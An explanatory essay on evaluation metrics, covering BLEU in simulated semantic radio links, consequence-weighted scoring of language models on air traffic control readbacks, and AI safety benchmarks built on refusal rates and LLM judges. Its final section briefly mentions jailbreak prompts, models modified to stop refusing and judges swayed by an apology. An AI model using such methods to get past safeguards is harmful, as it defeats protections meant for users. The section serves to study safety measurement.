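The sender's device first passes the sentence through a semantic encoder, a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting its context. A second network, the channel encoder, converts these lists into symbols for the radio. Each symbol is a pair of numbers that sets the strength and phase of a radio wave. A real transmitter would now broadcast the wave, but in DeepSC's tests a computer calculates what would arrive:

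$$y = hx + n$$

Here x stands for the transmitted symbols and y for the received ones. The factor h represents how the surroundings change the wave, for example by weakening it, and n is random noise. In the simplest simulated channel h is 1, so only noise alters the signal. In a Rayleigh fading channel, which imitates a place where buildings scatter the signal, the program draws h at random. If x is 1, h is 0.5 and n is 0.1, the receiver gets 0.6. If it has the value of h, it can divide by it and recover 1.2, which is close to the transmitted value. If h falls to 0.1 and the noise stays the same, the division gives 2.0. The DeepSC tests give the receiver the exact value of h, whereas a real receiver has to estimate it.

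A channel decoder then estimates the encoded lists from the noisy symbols, and a semantic decoder turns them into a sentence by choosing the likeliest word in its dictionary for each position. Xie and colleagues trained these networks together on Europarl, about two million sentences from European Parliament proceedings, until the output words matched the input as closely as possible. Because the channel is an equation, the training program can trace an error in the output back through it to the sender's networks. BLEU is used only after training. *Semantic Communications* (2022) explains that neither BLEU nor sentence similarity can serve as the training objective, because the gradients that guide the training would vanish.

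### BLEU against signal strength

Papers in this field typically plot BLEU against the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels (dB). At 10 dB the signal is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at 20 dB it is a hundred times as powerful. Xie and colleagues compared DeepSC with conventional methods that compress the text and add error-correcting bits, giving each the same number of symbols. On the noise-only channel, DeepSC did better when the signal was weak, but above about 12 dB one of the conventional methods did better. With Rayleigh fading, DeepSC did better than all the conventional methods.

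On the noise-only channel above 6 dB, DeepSC scored more than 0.9 on BLEU for single words. At a score of 0.9, roughly one word in ten is wrong. Xie and colleagues take the result to mean that people can understand the texts well, but they didn't test this with any readers.

The BLEU formula printed in the DeepSC paper also reverses the length penalty, so it penalises long outputs instead of short ones. If a receiver cut "it is an important step towards equal rights for all passengers" to its first five words, the result would score a perfect 1 under the printed formula but 0.30 under the standard one. The error may be only in the printed formula, since the researchers could have computed their scores with correct software. But the same formula reappears in a 2026 paper discussed below.

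### Unfamiliar text

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Pre-Trained Language Model with Physical Layer Communications*, built a more realistic simulation, with error-correcting codes and other functions from the 5G standard. Their system starts from BART, a language model already trained on a large body of text. It matches BART's internal numbers to the nearest entries in a codebook that both devices hold, and sends the positions of those entries. Sending the numbers directly is risky because one flipped bit can turn a stored 1.0 into infinity. When Lee and colleagues did so over a noisy simulated channel, the BLEU score was zero.

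They trained their system and two earlier ones on Europarl, then tested all three on more Europarl sentences and on 1,000 image captions from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The table gives results for a Rayleigh channel at 7 dB, the ratio of the energy of each bit to the noise. BLEU here counts only matching four-word sequences. The similarity score compares embeddings of the original and received sentences.

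| System | BLEU, Europarl | BLEU, Flickr | Similarity, Europarl | Similarity, Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSC | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Seq2Seq-SC | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Lee and colleagues' system | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.9998 |

DeepSC turned a caption about a man pushing a bicycle along a beach at sunset into "a man between a pity along the bureau as the danish sets". It had replaced words in the caption with parliamentary vocabulary, such as "bureau" and "danish". Testing DeepSC only on parliamentary text would not have revealed this weakness.

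The score also depended on which radio channel was simulated. Lee and colleagues adjusted their system to one standard radio channel model. At 2 dB, it scored 0.73 on that model but 0.54 on another not used in training. They add that such models often differ significantly from real channels.

### New scores beside BLEU

*Semantic Communication for 6G Networks* (Shafi, Pandya and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a system that transmits only the words it rates as important. The paper reports three scores besides BLEU because BLEU penalises synonyms. Semantic similarity compares embeddings from BERT, a language model. Semantic accuracy is the share of the output's words that also occur in the original, and semantic completeness is the share of the original's words that occur in the output. In a simulated Rayleigh channel, BLEU reached about 0.72 at 20 dB, while the other three scores each exceeded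 0.90.

The higher numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Semantic accuracy is the single-word precision from the BLEU formula. It is almost always higher than BLEU because it ignores longer runs of words, and it still counts synonyms as errors. Neither accuracy nor completeness depends on word order, so a message that swapped the names of the patient and the donor would score 1 on both. The medicine warning that lost its "not" would score 1 for accuracy and 0.9 for completeness, compared with 0.80 on BLEU.

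Accuracy and completeness both start from the same number of matching words, but accuracy divides it by the length of the output and completeness by the length of the original. A small gap between the two scores therefore shows only that the output and the original are about equally long. Shafi and colleagues also argue that the small gap indicates minimal hallucination, meaning content that the sender never sent, but at 0 dB the scores were about 0.19 and 0.18 even though about four-fifths of the output's words did not match the original.

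Similarity scores allow for synonyms, but Lee and colleagues warn that BERT's embeddings may miss differences in meaning unless the model is fine-tuned to compare sentences. They used a version fine-tuned for this.

### Why researchers keep using BLEU

BLEU is arguably more useful here than in translation. A sentence can have many good translations, but when a receiver reconstructs a message, only the sender's original sentence is certain to be correct. A perfect score on every message would mean that they had all arrived unchanged. Simulation also lets researchers repeat a test under identical conditions and try thousands of signal levels that would be hard to arrange outdoors.

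As in machine translation, BLEU can also help developers choose between early designs. *Deep Learning-Empowered Semantic Communication Systems with a Shared Knowledge Base* (2023) reports an average BLEU score 11.77% higher than DeepSC's on a noise-only channel, with 81% of the transmitted symbols. That is a sensible reason to study the newer design further. BLEU also showed DeepSC's trouble with captions, and it was the least favorable measure for the system from March 2026. At 10 dB that system scored about 0.1, while an older neural method scored about 0.47, even though semantic communication is supposed to help most when signals are weak.

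*Multiple Access in the Era of Distributed Computing and Edge Intelligence* (2024) names BLEU and sentence similarity as the two most representative measures for text, and describes similarity as more common in recent work. But a receiver cannot use either measure to check whether the message on the screen is the one the sender wrote.

### Errors the receiver can't see

Xie and colleagues show how several systems reconstructed the sentence about passengers after it was sent over a Rayleigh channel at 18 dB. DeepSC reproduced it exactly. An older neural system returned "it is an essential way towards our principles for democracy". A conventional method returned "rt is a imeomant step tomdrt equal rights for atp passurerrs".

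Both wrong outputs have a single-word BLEU score of 0.45, because five words in each match the original, but they would affect a reader very differently. The garbled line is obviously damaged, and a patient reader could still work out that it concerns equal rights. The line about democracy reads like something a member of parliament might say, so its recipient has no reason to doubt it.

A conventional link can also avoid delivering the garbled line. Before transmission, the sender's device computes a short checksum from the bits and attaches it. The receiver's device repeats the calculation and requests the data again if the results differ. Damaged messages rarely pass the check. Xie and colleagues allowed every method a fixed number of symbols, so their garbled examples show what a conventional method produces without a second attempt. Lee and colleagues also left out retransmission and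 list this as a limitation. They point out that some real links do without it, including broadcasts, certain satellite connections and links carrying messages too urgent to wait.

A neural decoder like DeepSC's cannot misspell a word, because it can only choose from its dictionary. When noise destroys part of the signal, it fills the gap with words that were probable in its training data. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), a survey of work on satellite and airborne links, warns that such decoders can produce convincing but wrong content from a badly corrupted signal, with no sign that anything has changed. In its example, the decoder adds a structure to a satellite image that isn't on the ground. The usual checks may not catch such errors, because meaning can fail while packet delivery and bit error rates remain acceptable, as *Secure Semantic Communications via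 AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Engineers are working on remedies. *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications* (2026) keeps the checksum and adds a test of whether the decoded text is plausible, with a retransmission if either check fails. A plausibility test alone would have passed the sentence about democracy. The paper therefore also describes a method in which a language model proposes several repairs, and the receiver re-encodes each one and keeps the version closest to the signal that arrived. *LLM-Assisted LDPC Decoding via Syndrome-Verified Semantic Priors* (2026) accepts a language model's corrections only if they fit the mathematical constraints of the error-correcting code. It criticises an alternative that accepts the model's most consistent answer, since a model can be consistently wrong.

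The hazard therefore depends on design, and a semantic system that keeps these checks could be much safer than DeepSC. The checks can confirm that the receiver recovered what the sender's encoder transmitted, but they can't detect meaning that the encoder discarded before transmission. Shafi and colleagues' system reduces "DNN is trained on large dataset" to two things and the relation between them, and gives low priority to function words. If someone added "not" to the sentence, the system could transmit the same three items unless it treated the negation as part of the relation. Their procedure calls for sending more when meaning has been lost, but it detects the loss by comparing the output with the original. That comparison is possible in a simulation, where one computer holds both texts, but a real receiver has only the output.

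The survey of satellite and airborne links lists further safeguards, such as estimating the decoder's uncertainty and returning to ordinary bit-by-bit transmission when confidence is low. It found no work that had combined or evaluated these safeguards for generative systems in those networks. Measuring hallucination is also a problem. One method described in *Wireless Hallucination in Generative AI-enabled Communications* (2025) measures it by sentence similarity, which again requires the original message.

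### What a test with people would add

A simulation settles in advance several things that vary in use.

| | What the simulation fixes | What a test with real senders and receivers would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | An equation with chosen fading and noise | Errors as people move about, go indoors and share the network |
| Corpus | Parliamentary speeches or photo captions | Errors in users' own messages, including names, numbers and negations |
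| Reader | Nobody; a program compares two texts | What recipients understand, and whether they notice a wrong message |
| Purpose | Reproducing the sentence | Whether recipients do the right thing, how long it takes and what harm mistakes cause |

Over-the-air trials replace the simulated channel with a real one. Li, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-RF-Chain Multiuser Semantic Communications via Metasurface Modulation*, sent Europarl sentences to up to seven receivers at once, using a panel of 400 small elements that alter the radio waves they reflect. They first measured the channels to the receivers and adjusted the system to match. For measurement, they held each symbol for a tenth of a second, so a sentence of up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 48 seconds. Symbols in 5G last millionths of a second, and the researchers cite faster hardware that could switch that fast.

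Li and colleagues print an example in which "praiseworthy" became "inspiring" and "predict" became "foresee", while the conventional outputs were visibly garbled. They describe both substitutions as preserving the meaning. That seems fair for "foresee", but a report can be praiseworthy without inspiring anyone, and the member who wrote the sentence might have objected to "inspiring".

Such trials with text appear to be rare. *Bridging Neural Networks and Wireless Systems with MIMO-OFDM Semantic Communications* (2025) instead describes a prototype that sends images between radios about a metre apart, and *Semantic-Aware Joint Source-Channel Optimization for Encoder-Agnostic Digital Video Communication* (2026) describes one that sends video between two laptops with software-controlled radios. The prototype in *Semantic Multiplexing* (2025) operated in a conference room. Studies with human readers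 seem rarer still. Xie, Lee, Shafi and Li all judged text without human readers, so their work does not measure how often a person would believe a false message.

Some researchers call for broader evaluation. *Semantic Communications* (2026) holds that evaluators should check generated content for accuracy and consistency with what the sender transmitted, as well as for fluency. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Semantic Communication for Collective Autonomous Agents*, would also measure task completion, delay and safety risk. They write about robots but give an example with two warehouse workers, one of whom asks the other to bring the blue component on the shelf. If there are several blue components, the second worker has to ask for the model number, so delivering the request word for word would not be enough to complete the task.

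A trial could give pairs of workers like these a semantic link or a conventional one with retransmission, and include messages in which one word determines the right action. Researchers would record what the recipients did, when they asked for clarification and which wrong messages they acted on. They would also have to count messages that arrived late or not at all, because a conventional link that delivers nothing when the signal is weak can also leave someone in danger.

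## Air traffic control instructions scored by consequence

On a semantic radio link, the receiver can't check whether the sentence on the screen is the one the sender wrote. Pilots and air traffic controllers check spoken instructions with a procedure called the readback. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) explains that the recipient of an instruction must repeat its key elements, and the person who gave it listens and confirms that the repetition is correct. If a controller tells a flight to climb to 25,000 feet and the pilot reads back 35,000, the controller should notice and correct it.

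Controllers can miss a wrong readback, so researchers are developing software to check readbacks. One such system transcribes the controller and the pilot, extracts the callsign (the name that identifies a flight on the radio), the command and any numbers from each transcript, and compares the two. In one test case, the pilot left the airline's prefix off the callsign but repeated the new radio frequency correctly, and the system accepted the readback. Such software has to separate harmless differences from dangerous ones, which a count of shared words can't do.

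In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models handle air traffic control messages. They asked 40 controllers how serious each kind of error would be and built the answers into the scoring.

### Instructions and readbacks

The first test uses 500 instructions from public recordings of American and European air traffic. Five controllers marked up the text of each one, identifying the actions it orders, such as a climb or a turn, and the items each action needs, such as a callsign and an altitude. More than a third of the instructions order several actions. Just over half contain a condition, such as "after passing RIVER", where RIVER is a named point on the route. A model receives the text and must produce the same markup.

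For the second test, the researchers constructed 1,000 readbacks, most of them with deliberate errors.

| Risk level | Readbacks | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | An exact repetition, harmless filler words, or a number in another format |
| High | 300 | A wrong or missing speed or frequency, or a missing condition |
| Critical | 300 | A wrong or missing altitude, heading or runway, or a wrong callsign |
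| Extreme | 100 | Two or more critical items wrong at once |

A model has to classify each readback as correct or incorrect and, if it is incorrect, label the type of error, the item affected and the level of risk.

### From severity ratings to weights

Thirty of the 40 controllers worked in China, five in Singapore and five in India. They rated, from 0 to 10, how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each type of item. The researchers divided each average by the highest one and rounded the results to a few levels. Altitudes, runways and callsigns all averaged about 8.8 and received a weight of 1.0. Headings (compass directions), taxiways and points on the route received 0.8, conditions 0.5, and speeds and frequencies 0.4. The rounding was fairly coarse, so speed, which averaged 2.55 (29% of the highest average), received the same weight as frequency, which averaged 3.90.

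The order of severity also depended on how the question was asked. In the general ratings, callsigns scored 8.78 and headings 7.15. When the questionnaire described specific mistakes, the controllers gave a heading error 8.20 and a callsign error 7.20. The second set of answers only roughly matches the order of the weights, which Chang and colleagues write that it confirms.

### F1 and the two weighted scores

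The conventional score in the study is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the items a model returned that are correct, and recall is the share of the items it should have returned that it found. If a model returns ten items, eight of them correct, and misses another eight, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, here about 0.62. Every item counts equally, so missing an altitude lowers the score no more than missing the name of a control tower.

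The researchers replaced F1 with two scores that use the controllers' weights:

$$\text{Linear} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Geometric} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i \log(e + m_i)}{\sum_i w_i}\right)$$

Here w is an item's weight, and m is 1 if the model recovered the item and 0 if it didn't. The constant e, set to 0.00001, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. If the model fails to identify an action, both scores for that action are zero. For an instruction with several actions, the score is a weighted average.

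Take an order to climb that contains a callsign (weight 1.0), an altitude (1.0) and a condition (0.5), for a total weight of 2.5.

| What the model misses | Linear score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Condition | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Altitude | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Callsign and altitude | 0.20 | 0.0001 |

Without the altitude, the model recovers 1.5 of the 2.5 points, for a linear score of 0.60. The geometric score is exp(1.0 × log 0.00001 / 2.5), or 0.01. The researchers wanted a score in which many minor successes can't make up for one serious omission, and took the idea partly from BLEU, which also uses a geometric mean.

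Two real outputs had similar F1 scores but very different geometric scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, processed an instruction for the flight "norshuttle four five zero two" to climb, but it attached "norshuttle" to the name of a point on the route and lost the callsign. Its F1 was 0.889 and its geometric score was 0.01. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus omitted the word "tower" from an instruction to call the tower on a given frequency. Its F1 was 0.909 and its geometric score was 0.824, because a pilot with the right frequency would still reach the right person.

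Because each item is either recovered or missed, the geometric score for a single action reduces to 0.00001 raised to the power of the missed share of the weight. That share is 1 minus the linear score, so the two scores always rank outputs in the same order for instructions with one action. The rankings can differ once an evaluator averages the scores over several instructions. Suppose one system drops the condition from two orders like the one above, while another gets the altitude wrong in the first and handles the second perfectly. Both average 0.80 on the linear score. On the geometric score, the first system averages 0.10 and the second about 0.51, although the second made the more serious mistake. The average geometric score over a test set depends mainly on how many answers are complete, and much less on how serious the errors are in the rest.

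The scores also depend on the constant e. Raising it to 0.001 would lift the score for the missing altitude from 0.01 to 0.06, and for the missing condition from 0.10 to 0.25. Yet Chang and colleagues report that varying e over four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

### How the models scored

The table shows results for all eight models when they received only definitions of the task. The last column gives the share of instructions for which a model recovered every action and required item.

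| Model | F1 | Linear | Geometric | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.541 | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.451 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 | 0.746 | 0.487 | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 | 0.667 | 0.338 | 26% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.343 | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.431 | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 | 0.561 | 0.255 | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.109 | 8% |

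The geometric formula would produce lower numbers than F1 for almost any imperfect system. The gap between the two scores therefore can't by itself show that conventional scores overstate reliability, though Chang and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. The linear score uses the same weights and is higher than F1 for most of the models. The complete answers are better evidence, because a buyer who saw GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.737 might not guess that it had missed or mislabelled something in more than half of the instructions. The choice of score also changes the ranking, with Claude Haiku 4.5 sixth on F1 and fourth on the geometric score.

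Some of the apparent misses were differences in format. In "turn left heading two eight zero", the controllers' markup separates the action, "turn left", from the heading. A model that returned the whole phrase as the action received no credit for the heading, even though its answer included the number. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of the 93 instructions with a numerical heading. The geometric score magnifies these differences because one unmatched item is enough to bring an action's score close to zero.

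Conditions had a larger effect. Across the eight models, 3,330 of 5,864 actions scored below 0.10, and half of these lacked a condition. When the researchers made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's geometric score rose from 0.54 to 0.71, close to its F1. There is a good case for requiring conditions, since omitting "after passing RIVER" can put an aircraft in the wrong place. But the prompts also class "radar contact" as a condition, and that phrase only tells pilots that the controller has identified them on radar.

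To test whether the scores matched expert judgment, the researchers had controllers rate 200 model outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the meaning of the instruction. Five controllers rated each output. The correlation with their ratings was 0.68 for the geometric score, 0.59 for the linear score and 0.44 for F1. This is the study's best evidence for weighting by consequence, but even a correlation of 0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation in the ratings. It would also count as low by the thresholds that Reiter applied to BLEU, though most metrics correlate less closely with human ratings on single outputs than on whole systems.

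In a second comparison, controllers chose the safer of two outputs, one of which had a higher F1 but had lost a critical item. The geometric score matched their choices 76% of the time, the linear score 64% and F1 41%. If every pair followed this design, controllers preferred the output missing the critical item in about two in five pairs, since F1 always favours that output. Either some of the outputs that kept the critical item had other serious faults, or controllers don't always regard items in the "critical" category as decisive.

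### Judging how dangerous a readback is

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had nearly equal geometric scores on the first test, 0.338 and 0.343. On the second, GPT-4o-mini understated the risk in 45.9% of readbacks and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%. The risk of a correct readback can't be understated, so GPT-4o-mini must have understated the risk in about two-thirds of the 700 faulty ones. A hospital or an airport that compared these models on extraction alone would not have seen this difference.

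The two models were similarly accurate at deciding whether a readback was correct, at 79.4% and 77.8%. Both scores are less than 10 percentage points above the 70% that a program would get by rejecting every readback. When GPT-4o-mini understated an error's severity, it was nearly always by one level. That can mean rating a critical error as high-risk or passing a high-risk error as correct. The second is worse in practice because the controller would receive no alert.

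A model can also avoid understating risk by exaggerating it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, understated the risk in 3.1% of readbacks but chose the right level in only 24.4%. Answering "high" every time would have been right 30% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs both figures, and to judge a working alarm would also need its false alarm rate in ordinary traffic. If one readback in a hundred were wrong and a checker flagged 5% of the correct ones, controllers would hear about five false alarms for every real error. The test can't be used to measure the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic because its mix of errors covers each type equally. Chang and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate how often errors occur in live traffic.

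### Better prompts and further training

Scores depended heavily on the prompt. Four models averaged 0.319 on the geometric score with definitions alone, 0.421 with written rules added, and 0.638 with worked examples instead of the rules. With both rules and examples, they averaged 0.598, slightly less than with examples alone. Exact recovery of headings rose from 21% to 77% with the fullest prompt. The models had usually kept the heading number even before this, so much of that gain probably came from learning where the markup divides a phrase.

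For readbacks, the fullest prompt included a table assigning a risk level to each type of error and an instruction to follow it exactly. GPT-4o-mini's rate of understatement fell from 45.9% to 4.9%, but it still chose the right level only 54% of the time. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this mainly tests whether a model can follow their categories once it has identified the error. A real controller would also judge risk by the nearby traffic, which the text doesn't include.

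The researchers also fine-tuned three small models, which means they trained them further on examples of the task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's geometric score from 0.109 to 0.515. A version that penalised mistakes on critical items more heavily reached 0.686, above GPT-5.4's score without examples. The comparison between the two versions isn't quite fair, because the second was trained on the data three times and the first only twice.

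Fine-tuning raised the share of readbacks assigned the correct risk level from between 24% and 38% to more than 90% for all three models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 93.6%, but it no longer tended to overstate the risk, and the share of readbacks in which it understated the risk rose from 3.1% to 8.0%. The training and test examples came from the same set of error types, so these results can't show how the models would handle errors outside that set.

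The tests of commercial models date from April and May 2026, and developers have since released stronger models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current systems can do, but a buyer comparing newer models would still have to choose between the same metrics.

### From text to speech and conversation

Controllers and pilots talk over noisy radios, so even a perfect score on text would leave out errors in transcribing their speech. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, May 2026) measured the effect of having software transcribe the speech first. It used about 1,000 messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport and a linear score that also weights errors by consequence. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.45 on clean transcripts. With transcripts from five speech recognition systems, it scored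 between 0.01 and 0.07 and got no message completely right. These speech recognition systems were general-purpose, and ones trained on air traffic recordings should do better, but the drop is large enough that a developer would have to test transcription and interpretation together.

Conversation is also harder to evaluate because each message depends on those before it. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models reply as the controller to a fixed record of one pilot's messages on a flight around San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5, as judge, gave the replies about 4.1 out of 5 for handling callsigns but only 2.1 for correctness. One human expert who checked 180 replies was more lenient but also rated correctness lowest. The expert could see the judge's scores, so the two sets of ratings weren't independent.

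Ghazanfari and colleagues also found that a single-word version of BLEU was little help in judging individual replies, because it stayed flat for replies rated from 1 to 4 and rose only for those rated 5. Fluent mistakes are hard to notice on the radio too. A real pilot might have questioned some of them, but the recorded pilot carried on regardless. The researchers recommend keeping such models out of the control loop and suggest safer uses, such as training simulators.

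Air traffic agencies already use AI for other work. SMART, which the US Federal Aviation Administration launched in September 2026, combines about 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather (Ryan, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, 2026). A score for extracting callsigns would provide no evidence about that tool's safety.

Chang and colleagues state that their results don't establish readiness for deployment. Their geometric score is a better proxy than F1 because it comes closer to controllers' judgments, but the evidence comes only from written transcripts and constructed readbacks. No controller used a model's output to direct an aircraft, even in a simulator. A simulator trial could measure whether alerts help controllers catch wrong readbacks, and whether controllers listen less carefully once they expect the software to catch the errors.

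### Whose judgment the weights record

Controllers are stakeholders in this technology because they would have to work with it. In the August study, they labelled the instructions, rated the severity of errors and judged the models' outputs, which is far more involvement than BLEU requires. But the researchers had already chosen the items and the risk levels, and the questionnaire had no questions about whether controllers wanted such a system or what they would use it for.

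A different panel could have produced different weights. For the May paper, Chang and colleagues surveyed five tower controllers at Beijing Capital Airport about messages on the ground, and their answers gave conditions a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.50 in August. Both weights may be reasonable, since an aircraft that ignores an order to stop before a runway can cause a collision within seconds. But with the May weight, missing the condition in the earlier example would score 0.02 instead of 0.10. The August controllers also disagreed more about conditions than about any other item.

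The weights had very little effect on the averages. Giving every item the same weight moved GPT-5.4's geometric score from 0.541 to 0.530, changed no model's score by more than 0.02, and left the ranking the same. This eases the concern that 30 controllers in China determined the results for American and European recordings. It also means that the 40 controllers' severity ratings barely affected the outcome of the first test. The choices of which items to require and how to combine them had much more influence.

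The ratings had more effect on the second test, where the "correct" risk levels are based on them. Half of the controllers classed a dropped condition as high risk, and another 45% put it higher. The researchers used the most common answer, so a model that rated the error high risk received full credit, although nearly half of the panel would have said it understated the danger.

Pilots, who read instructions back to controllers, did not take part in the survey. They could have said which instructions are hardest to take in during a busy approach, and which wrong ones they would probably question. Passengers can't be expected to rate the severity of a wrong heading, but they bear the consequences, so they have an interest in how many missed errors are acceptable in exchange for fewer false alarms. The welfare recipients Amsterdam consulted had a similar interest in how the city used its model.

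## Benchmarks built to measure safety

BLEU and F1 measure how closely an output matches an answer key, and neither was designed to detect danger. They are arguably easy targets for a critic of benchmarks, because many newer benchmarks test the safety of language models directly. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that developers cite the results of these tests when they release a model, and that independent auditors use them when advising on deployment.

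In a typical safety benchmark, an evaluator sends a model a fixed list of requests that the model should refuse, such as asking for help with a scam. A judge, usually another language model with written instructions, reads each reply and decides whether it is harmful. The result is often a refusal rate, the share of requests the model refused.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines one such benchmark, AIR 2024, in detail. The benchmark's list of risks comes from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. GPT-4o judges the replies, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply and 0 for harmful compliance. The refusal rate is the share of replies that score 1. This is a clear advance on BLEU because the judge assesses what a reply would help someone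 do. But the refusal rate is still a proxy for safety, because no real person receives the replies or acts on them.

### What 210 benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them with the Rumsfeld matrix, a grid that risk managers use to classify risks by whether people have foreseen them and whether people understand them. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined risks with known triggers, such as a standard set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Another 33 are designed to find new ways to trigger a known risk. Five cover problems that machine learning researchers have documented but rarely treat as safety matters, such as models performing worse on unfamiliar data. Only two are designed to find failures that nobody had predicted. One of these, LLMArena, has several models interact, which can expose problems such as herding.

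Checking for known dangers is reasonable, and a model that fails such a check may have a serious fault. The problem is that a buyer may take a pass to mean the model is safe in general. Benchmark makers could help prevent this by listing the risks they left out, but only 72 of the 210 did so.

Most of the benchmarks also treat all failures alike. For 79% of them, the main or only result is a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The levels in the other 22 come from the researchers' own judgment or a language model's labels, or are unexplained. The air traffic researchers who asked 40 controllers to rate errors were unusually careful by comparison.

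Of the benchmarks, 68% consist of single questions and answers, so they can't detect a model that gives in the third time a user asks. One researcher classified the benchmarks and a second checked the work, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. The imbalances are large enough that a few misclassified benchmarks would hardly change them.

### From refusal rates to exposure

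A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction that multiplies the failure rate by the request's prevalence:

$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence in real use}$$

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from AIR 2024 and prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions.

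| Type of request | Refusal rate | Not refused | Prevalence | Exposure | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 11 |
| Hate | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 69 |

The two refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high for hate as for self-harm. Within one type of request, the correction multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, so it leaves the ranking of models unchanged. It is mainly useful for deciding which danger to work on first.

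The estimate depends on generous assumptions. It counts every reply short of a clear refusal as a failure, including ambiguous ones that earn half a mark. It also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's mostly machine-written prompts. Reynolds warned about this kind of step in combining separate studies. WildChat's users may also differ from those of a particular product. For instance, if one in 50 messages to a counselling app concerned self-harm, the same refusal rate would give 440 failures per million queries instead of 11. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and present the calculation as a demonstration.

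Exposure doesn't include severity either. If the average failure on self-harm did more than about six times as much damage as the average failure on hate, self-harm would be the larger risk despite its lower exposure.

In another worked example, Yu and colleagues estimate what jailbreaks involving copyright might cost a company. On the HarmBench benchmark, 0.6% of such attempts succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. The example assumes a platform with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year, of which 1% are such attempts, giving about 220 failures a year. If 0.2% of these led to a legal claim and a typical award was $31,591, the expected cost would be about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. The 0.2% is the ratio of American copyright lawsuits to takedown notices, so the calculation treats every failure as if a copyright owner had noticed it and complained,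 and it counts only what the company might pay.

Refusal may be the wrong goal in some conversations. A teenager who tells a chatbot about self-injury, for example, probably needs a caring answer more. Yu and colleagues therefore built a trial benchmark that grades replies to simulated American teenagers on qualities such as empathy. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the calculation puts ChatGPT's reach at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A health ministry would therefore have good reason to look at ChatGPT first, even though the equal failure rates give a parent no reason to prefer either chatbot.

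### The same answers under five judges

The failure rate in these calculations also depends on which judge scores the answers. To measure how much, Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five benchmarks whose categories of harm all come from the usage policies of major AI companies. They ran the five sets of prompts on 13 open models: four standard ones, three modified to stop them refusing, and six that developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five benchmarks' judges scored that same answer, so any difference between its scores came from the judge and its instructions.

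The table shows how the five judges scored the answers to one set of prompts, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions.

| Judge taken from | What counts as unsafe | Share of answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance against policy | 29% |
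| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The first judge is nearly useless because it rates almost any reply as unsafe, and an evaluator would probably notice this. The other four look reasonable, but their highest result is almost four times their lowest.

Overall, changing the judge moved the results more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across judges and 9.9 across prompts. The judge had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive. They also didn't separate the effect of the judging model from that of its instructions. Earlier work they cite suggests that style matters too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that an apology at the start of a reply could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%.

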